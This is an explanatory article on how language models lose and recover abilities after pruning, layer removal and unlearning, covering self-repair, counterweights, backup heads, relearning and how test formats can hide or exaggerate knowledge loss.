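In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that models lost facts from their training before they lost the ability to use information in the prompt. Models recalled significantly fewer facts when their size was cut by more than 30%. But cutting it by 60% to 70% largely preserved their ability to use the prompt, such as by finding an answer in a long text or working out a rule from examples. This held both for pruning individual weights and for training a smaller model from the start.

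The type of pruning explains part of the difference from the 2026 results. Pruning individual weights leaves every layer in place, so the model can still carry out its steps in the usual order but has less room to store facts. Removing layers removes some of those steps, and the remaining layers receive inputs they never received in training. A small model trained from scratch may also have few layers, but it learned to work with them.

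The studies also compared different abilities. Jin and colleagues compared recalling facts with using information in a prompt, and their finding could hold even if mathematics fails before both. The later studies mostly measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which include the right answer among the options, so a model that has trouble recalling a fact may still recognise it.

The smart-home result is harder to reconcile with theirs. The prompt lists the home's devices, so the model can find the right one there, but it learned the usual operations in training. If using the prompt were the more robust ability, accuracy on devices should have held up better than accuracy on operations, but it held up slightly worse. The extra training after pruning may explain this, because it gave the models thousands of chances to relearn a short list of operations. The pruning methods also removed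 whole layers or channels instead of scattered weights.

### Answers that drop from first place to third

Asking the same questions in two formats removes some of this confusion. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B questions in nine languages, first as open questions and then with four options. They pruned half of the model's weights with Wanda, which removes weights with little influence, judged by their size and the usual strength of their inputs. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

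They then looked only at questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats. In English, the pruned model could no longer produce the answer to 12% of these but still picked it from the options. The figure was 34% for Russian, 39% for Swahili and 50% for Bengali. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because a model guessing among four options would have failed three questions in both formats for every one it got right only by picking, and the pruned model failed few in both.

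On these questions, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. The model normally gives only its first choice, so a small drop is enough to lose the answer. Suppose the right answer has a score of 10, its closest rival has 9, and the best wrong option on a multiple-choice test has 5. If damage lowers the right answer's score to 8, the model fails the open question but still passes the multiple-choice version, where the right answer leads by three points. Multiple-choice tests miss the damage because their wrong options are usually weaker than the answers the model would come up with itself.

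Wen and colleagues say pruning demotes the answers rather than erasing them, and further tests support this. When they let the model answer each question ten times with some randomness and counted any right answer as a success, pruning lowered the success rate only from 57.0% to 56.3%, while accuracy on first choices fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. Showing the model one solved example before each question reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

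Given ten attempts, the pruned model correctly answered only 30% of the questions on which its first choice was wrong. The figure was 59% for Swahili but only 12% for Bengali, even though the two-format test had shown that the model could still recognise many Bengali answers it no longer produced. Even when one of the ten attempts is right, someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one it is.

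One example shows how much the measured loss depends on scoring. The question was when the Azores were discovered. The intact model's answer was "Around 1427" and the pruned model's was "the 15th century". The test counts the second answer as wrong, even though 1427 is in the 15th century. The pruned model's answer is less precise but doesn't contradict the original, much as the smart-home models lost details before general forms.

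The questions also came with a passage containing the answer, so this experiment tested reading more than recall. It doesn't show whether pruning demotes facts stored in the weights in the same way. In smaller Qwen3 models, pruning reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions at least as much as on open-ended ones. Those models often seem to have lost the answer altogether.

### Models that reach an answer and keep going

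Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, can also fail by never finishing. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several of these models in *To Reason but Not to Stop* and found that this happened often. The table covers difficult mathematics problems that the intact DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had solved. The models could write up to 16,384 tokens.

| Outcome | 50% of weights removed | 60% of weights removed |
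|---|---|---|
| Still correct | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Did not finish | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Nearly all the additional failures between 50% and 60% were unfinished solutions. Of the unfinished solutions at 60%, 41.4% already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then wrote doubts about that answer or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Allowing four times as many tokens barely raised the pruned models' accuracy on a harder set of competition problems, even where many more solutions finished.

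When Nguyen and colleagues gave the moderately pruned model a finished solution written by the intact model, it still assigned a probability of 92% to the end-of-reasoning marker at the correct point. In its own text, however, it had become more likely to repeat an earlier paragraph, and once it had done so, it repeated another about a third of the time. With 70% of the weights removed, the probability of the marker at the correct point fell to 4%. Heavy pruning evidently damages the stopping signal itself, while moderate pruning mostly keeps the model from reaching the point where it would stop.

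They also found a direction in the residual stream that distinguished solutions that finished from those that looped. Adding it while the model wrote raised accuracy without retraining. In a pruned model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 67.6% to 72.5%, compared with 88.4% before pruning. This shows that some of the lost ability was still there, though most of the loss remained.

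The study's title is therefore only partly right. Nearly three-fifths of the unfinished solutions had no detectable right answer. If that share is typical of the problems in the table, the model reached the right answer but failed to stop on about 7% of all the problems, out of the 22% it no longer got right. Its accuracy on finished solutions is also high partly because it probably looped on the problems that were hardest for it.

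### Small errors in long answers

A long answer can fail even if pruning makes each step only slightly less reliable. If an answer has n steps that must all be right, and each is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ.

| Steps in the answer | Each step 99.9% reliable | Each step 99% reliable | Each step 97% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |
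| 10 | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |

If pruning lowered the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99%, accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point on a test with one-step answers, but from 82% to 13% on a test with 200-step answers. A uniform decline in a single skill can therefore look like the selective loss of long reasoning. The same applies to short answers in a strict format, where every token must be correct. A 40-token function call would be correct 67% of the time if each token were 99% reliable, but only 13% of the time at 95%.

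An arithmetic error early in a problem can carry through to the final answer. In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, a pruned model had to work out how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It set up the problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448 instead of 2,548. The final answer would have been wrong even if the second multiplication had been correct.

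But compounding can't explain all of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues tested their Qwen model on the same short sums in two ways, scoring either the first token alone or an answer the model wrote out freely.

| Model | First token correct | Written answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Pruned | 37% | 22% |
| Pruned and retrained | 74% | 59% |

Writing the answer out lowered the score by about 15 points whether or not the model was pruned. Pruning had damaged the arithmetic itself, because the first-token score fell too. If pruning had mainly made errors accumulate, only the written score would have fallen. The sums were short, so the test is weaker evidence about how errors accumulate over thousands of tokens.

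The formula also doesn't account for steps that don't matter or mistakes that the model corrects, and real solutions contain both. Huang and colleagues found that faults at most points in a mathematical solution made almost no difference. If a model's steps are 99% reliable and it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, it will do about as well as a model whose steps are 99.9% reliable. Damaging a model's ability to check its work could therefore do as much harm as making its steps less reliable.

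Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one trained to reason at length and one trained to answer more directly. On four difficult tests, the reasoning version wrote an average of 8,900 tokens per answer and the other 3,700. If errors simply compounded over longer answers, the reasoning version would suffer more from the same cut. But with three experts per token instead of eight, it kept 5.1 percentage points more of its original score than the other did. With fewer than three, both versions collapsed.

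## How networks recover from damage

Other things besides the damage affect a damaged model's test score. Later layers can make up for a missing part while the model is still processing the same text, which researchers call self-repair. Further training can rebuild a lost ability in other neurons. A model can also fail a test when the knowledge it needs is still in the network but doesn't show in its answers.

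### Repair within a single run

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a language model with seven billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed attention layers one at a time by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured the layer's importance in two ways. Its direct contribution is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The effect of removing it is how far that score falls when all the later layers run as usual.

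Removing a layer usually lowered the score of the model's leading answer by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers may also depend on it. After researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less after the attention layer was removed. In the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost points.

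An invented example shows how the two measures come apart.

| Part of the model | Points for the right answer, intact | Points after removing the head |
|---|---|---|
| An attention head | 1.0 | 0 |
| A later neuron that lowers the leading answer | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| A backup head | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The head contributes 1.0 point directly, but removing it causes a loss of only 0.4 points. Self-repair makes up the other 0.6: the backup head contributes 0.3 more, and the neuron subtracts 0.3 less.

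Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, removing the head reduced performance by less than the head's direct contribution. The repair was incomplete on average and varied so much from token to token that no simple rule described it. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

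They traced part of the repair to normalisation, which involves no backup at all. A head that supports the leading answer usually points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and the final normalisation then enlarges everything left in it. If the normalisation's divisor shrinks by a factor r, a head with a direct contribution of d changes an answer's score L by

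(r − 1) · L − r · d.

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and r is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the head appears less than half as important as its direct contribution suggests. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. In one small model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens to which a particular head contributed most. Setting that head's output to zero shrank the stream on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text shrank the stream on 91% of them.

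### Backups and counterweights

It is puzzling that a model can repair damage it never encounters in normal use. McGrath and colleagues' model could do this even though it was trained without dropout, which an early theory had credited because training with missing parts would reward having spares. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would have a similar effect.

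Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, that several heads can do the same job and the first to do it signals that it is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job. This explanation fits the backup heads that researchers had already found in GPT-2-small, which copy names on some texts but not on others, where earlier heads do it. The explanation fits less well with heads that do very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, because these don't seem to have backups.

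Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent repair does not require the network to respond to damage. They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from an opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the models' total preference for the right verdict. This swap inserts a false signal as well as removing the true one, so removal alone would probably reduce the preference by about half as much.

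They then varied the strength of the signal, λ, from 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), and measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the right verdict. A spare part that switches on only after a loss would contribute nothing until the signal fell below some level. Most of the later parts instead followed a straight line,

contribution = a + g · λ,

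where a and g are fixed for each part. With a = 0.5 and g = −1.5, for example, a neuron contributes −1.0 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is gone. It seems to come to the rescue, but it has followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative g a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well.

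The proportion of counterweights doesn't describe the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues tested only parts whose output weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, on one task at one token. Their account also allows for backups. A part with a = 0.5 and g = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone, as a dormant backup would. The straight line is therefore better evidence against a switch than against spare capacity.

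Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the change to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference probably comes from the kind of intervention. Swapping a neuron's signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, so normalisation has little to correct. This explanation would also fit Qin and colleagues' finding that reversing critical neurons did much less harm than zeroing them.

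Layers also partly cancel one another in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next one adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the outputs of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When two such outputs are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The second layer corrects more when the first layer's output is stronger, so weakening the first also weakens the correction. The pattern appears only with training.

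This makes the counterweight account more plausible, because it shows that opposition is common in undamaged networks. But the account can't explain all self-repair, because researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2, one of the two model families without the pattern.

### Smaller models that repair more

Several experiments found that larger models lose less when a part is removed, which stronger self-repair could explain. But Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for one skill in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should choose "Mary". Some heads retrieve the right name, and later suppression heads lower its score again. In six Pythia models, the researchers measured how far the right name's score was above the wrong one's, and removed retrieval heads until those heads'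 direct contribution to that lead had fallen by 0.5 points.

| Change in the right name's lead, in points | Pythia, 410 million weights | Pythia, 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Restored by weaker suppression | about +0.37 | about +0.05 |
| Restored by other parts and normalisation | about +0.18 | about +0.07 |
| Remaining change | +0.05 | −0.38 |

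The smallest model recovered the entire loss and slightly more, while about three-quarters of the loss remained in the largest. Most of the difference comes from suppression. Before the damage, the suppression heads lowered the right name's lead by about 1.1 points in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the small model had more suppression to release. The smaller models also tended to favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers and then correct the excess. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models need less of this correction because they form the answer more precisely, but have not tested this explanation by changing the suppression during training.

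A remaining loss of 0.38 points is small. Judging by the figures, the right name normally leads by about four points in the largest model, so the damage lowers its odds against the wrong name from about 55 to 1 to about 37 to 1. The finding is also compatible with the earlier ones. Griffiths and Musolesi removed a limited number of neurons from each layer whatever the model's size, whereas Gupta and colleagues removed enough heads to cause the same direct loss in every model. Removing one part may harm larger models less because each part contributes less, not because they repair the damage better.

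Repair can also determine which answer a model gives. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important retrieval heads triggered 0.97 points of repair. Even with many more heads removed, the right name still scored higher than the wrong one on average, but without repair the wrong name would have scored higher.

The same process can mislead engineers who compress models. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model at low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the final lead fell by only 0.54. They deliberately used a crude rounding method, so the figures don't describe good compression. Still, a method that looks harmless on a small model could damage this skill more in a large one, where less of the loss is repaired.

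### When removing a part changes nothing

Backups are also easy to miss when researchers search for important parts by removing them one at a time. In the example with the attention head, removing the backup from the intact model would lower performance by only 0.1 points, so it would rank near the bottom. Removing it after the main head would lower performance by 0.4 points. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this difference to find backups, by first removing the known heads and then looking for parts whose removal does more harm than it did in the intact model. The method found the backup heads that earlier work had documented for the task with Mary and John, and gave similar results on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The paper also shows mathematically that measuring single parts in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part unrelated to the task.

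The method needs a known set of main heads. Shilov and colleagues avoided this by testing every subset of the six neurons that determine which word follows "an". Six neurons have only 64 subsets, but twenty have more than a million, so researchers studying larger groups have to choose which combinations to remove.

Removing a useful part can leave a score unchanged because of redundancy, but also because another part stops opposing it. In the second case, the removed part's direct contribution overstates what the model gained from it. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which a part adds x points to an answer and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x. The intact model gains only 0.3x from the pair, so it loses only 0.3x when the first part is removed. The smaller figure is the relevant one for robustness, though tracing how the model reaches its answer also requires the larger one.

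### Relearning with other neurons

Unlike self-repair, retraining changes the network's weights, and it can restore abilities that no backup had preserved. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied this in small language models trained to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each one distinguished place names, permanently set the top half to zero, and retrained the damaged models on the same task.

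The table gives the models' F1 scores on all kinds of names. F1 combines how many of the names a model finds with how many of its finds are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 passes of retraining | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
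| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly 98% of the performance it had lost after two passes through the training data. The removed concept returned partly in earlier layers than before, and in neurons that had already responded to similar things. These neurons kept part of their old roles and came to respond to a mixture of old and new concepts. Relearning in these neurons makes sense if training changes weights in small steps, because a neuron that already responds to something similar needs to change less.

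The experiment is weaker evidence about removing one concept. The lesion removed half of the model's neurons, and DistilBERT's score fell by 96% on all names and by 95% on place names, so the loss was not selective. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more than four times as much damage as removing the chosen ones. The model recovered more slowly after random removal, which Lo and colleagues take as a sign that rapid relearning is specific to concept neurons. But the randomly damaged model had much more to regain, and its score rose more in the first two passes, by 0.111 compared with 0.069 for the model that lost the chosen neurons.

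Recovery isn't always this complete. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from larger language models, retraining restored only about half of the lost accuracy on short sums. The models and tasks differ, but one likely reason is that removing a whole layer also removes the neighbouring neurons that could have taken over the function of a lost one.

Retraining can also give a false impression that knowledge survived the damage. Lo and colleagues' models saw labelled place names again, so they could have learned the concept from scratch. A more informative test is to retrain a model on some of the missing facts and then measure its accuracy on others that can't be worked out from them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in 2024 with models that had supposedly been made to forget, according to 新智元. Accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to 88% of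 its original level, which means the models must still have held much of that knowledge.

### Forgetting that hides knowledge

Deeb and Roger's models had undergone unlearning, extra training meant to make a model forget chosen material, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Developers usually test the model on that material afterward. If it scores no better than guessing, the knowledge appears to be gone.

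In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested publicly available models produced by various unlearning methods. According to 新智元, they gave 23 models 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the usual format, where a model picks a letter from A to D, some models were right only about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

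The methods seem to hide knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupts the internal calculations, and the methods that look most successful on the usual test tend to work like this. In others, the right answer apparently forms in the middle layers, and later layers suppress it. This second pattern resembles the suppression that Gupta and colleagues found in undamaged models, and it may be easier to learn than real removal. Shone and Dunlap found that a fact is typically spread over many neurons, so erasing it would require many coordinated changes, while blocking an answer near the output may require fewer.

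A model that ranks the right answer first among four may still be unable to produce it unprompted or act on it. Some right answers may also look more plausible than the wrong ones, even to a model that knows nothing about the subject. Running the same test on models that never saw the material would help check for this. But guessing would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time, so plausible wording would have to help a great deal to explain a majority. The other nine models showed less knowledge on this test, but they may still have knowledge that it didn't detect.

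Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Models that appeared to have forgotten information on standard tests could reveal it when researchers altered the questions or used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the Microsoft team and its collaborators at the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. This is the highest figure, so it doesn't indicate the typical recovery rate.

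A test's format can make damage look smaller or larger than it is. Multiple-choice questions understated the damage to Wen and colleagues' pruned model, but they overstated how much knowledge many of the unlearned models had lost, because those models could no longer pick the letter of an answer to which they still assigned the highest probability.

Unlearning can train a network to suppress facts it still stores. Removing neurons involves no such training, but it can also make a fact seem lost when it isn't, by lowering the right answer's rank or by destroying the network's ability to respond in the required format, as pruning did in some language models. Evidence that the damage removed a fact is much stronger if the model fails in several formats, gives the right answer no higher probability than a model that never learned it, and doesn't regain the fact after retraining on related facts.
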